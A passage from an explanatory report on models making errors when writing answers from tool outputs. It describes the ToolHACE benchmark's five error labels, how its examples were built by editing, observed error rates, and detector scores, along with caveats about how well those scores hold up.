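A check can also remove right answers, as Kalai and colleagues' consistency check did with Gemini 3 Pro. That check still raised the model's score from 43 to 52 on a measure that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Whether a check is worth using depends on how much more harm a false answer does than a missing one. In a literature review for publication, a false answer usually does much more harm.

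### When the tool is right and the answer is wrong

Even when a tool's result is complete and correct, the model can still make errors when it writes the final answer. GPT-5-nano, for example, proposed links again after the urlhealth program had flagged them. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev et al., 2026) presents a collection of 48,741 examples for testing whether software can detect such errors. Each example contains a question, the tool's output, an answer and one of five labels.

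| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The answer agrees with the tool's output and covers the question | The tool returns sunny weather and 25 °C, and the answer gives both |
| Answer mismatch | The answer contradicts the output | The tool returns 17 "buy" ratings for Apple's shares, and the answer gives 30 |
| Overgeneration | The answer adds something the output does not support | After the weather report, the answer adds that such weather is typical for the region in summer |
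| Undergeneration | The answer leaves out something the user needed | The user asks for upcoming events, the tool returns two, and the answer lists one |
| Missing tool | The answer offers or claims an action that no available tool can perform | A system with only a weather tool offers to book a restaurant |

An omission can mislead a researcher as badly as a hallucination, though it isn't strictly one, since every sentence in the answer may be true. If a database returns two trials with opposite results and the answer describes only one, checking each sentence against the database will find no error.

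The team made most of the examples by editing. To create a mismatch, for instance, a program replaced values in the tool's output so that a previously correct answer no longer agreed with it. Editing shows exactly where the error is, but not how often models make such errors.

The team had four fairly small open-weight models write 9,163 answers from tool results already in the conversation. Language models acting as judges labelled 2,155 of these answers, or about 24 per cent, as faulty. Omissions made up 33 per cent of the faults and outright contradictions 14 per cent, so only about 3 per cent of all the answers contradicted the tool results. The total is rough because the team rechecked only a sample of the answers on which its first two judges disagreed. The team did not test any leading models.

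Because the four types of error occur in broadly similar proportions, Ivanov and colleagues conclude that the edited errors resemble the natural ones. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the judges of the natural answers used a different definition of "missing tool", which covered any added fact that the tool's output didn't support. In the rest of the collection, most such additions would count as overgeneration.

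The team then tested several detectors. The table gives their F1 scores out of 100, first for marking the exact words that are wrong, then for identifying the type of error in the whole answer. It lists omissions separately because an omission leaves no wrong words to mark.

| Detector | Exact words | Type of error | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.6, instructions only | 67.8 | 65.9 | 58.1 |
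| GPT-4o, instructions only | 65.8 | 65.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, instructions only | 65.5 | 64.5 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on errors in ordinary RAG answers | 44.3 | 72.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE | 79.0 | 95.4 | 93.3 |

A small model trained on these examples beat much larger ones that were only given instructions. Training on errors from ordinary retrieval systems helped less, especially with omissions. So a group that already checks its RAG answers for faithfulness can't assume the same checker will work on the output of a database or calculator.

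The trained model's score of 95.4 probably overstates how well it would work in practice, because the same editing methods produced most of the training and test examples, and a detector can learn to recognise traces of the editing. In an early version of the collection, 99 per cent of the "missing tool" examples ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like", so a program could have found them without reading the tool's output. The team fixed this and a similar problem with the length of answers, but other such problems may remain. The main results also don't give a separate score for errors that models made on their own, without editing, which a research group would need before relying on such a detector.
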